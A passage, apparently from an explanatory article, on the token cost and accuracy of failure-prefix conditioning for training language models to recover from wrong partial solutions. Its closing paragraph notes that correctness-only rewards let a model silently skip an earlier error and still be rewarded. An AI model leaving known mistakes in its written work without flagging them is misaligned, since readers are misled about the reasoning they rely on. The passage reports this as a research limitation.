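The token use of failure-prefix conditioning is easier to reduce. Most of the 5.3 billion tokens go into finding problems that the model rarely fails, and the researchers estimate that stopping at the first failure and testing fewer cuts would lower the total to about 0.75 billion. Cutting every failed solution halfway removes the need to test cuts. That version reached 44.3% on the benchmarks, 0.2 points below the full method, and recovered better at 30% prefixes. Finding failures will take more tokens for stronger models, since they fail less often on the problems developers already have.

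All of these methods measure recovery and assign rewards by whether the final answer is correct. A model that ignores the incorrect 82 without comment and answers 74 pens gets the same reward as one that points out the mistake. RL from wrong prefixes could therefore make answers more reliable while leaving uncorrected errors in the written solution.
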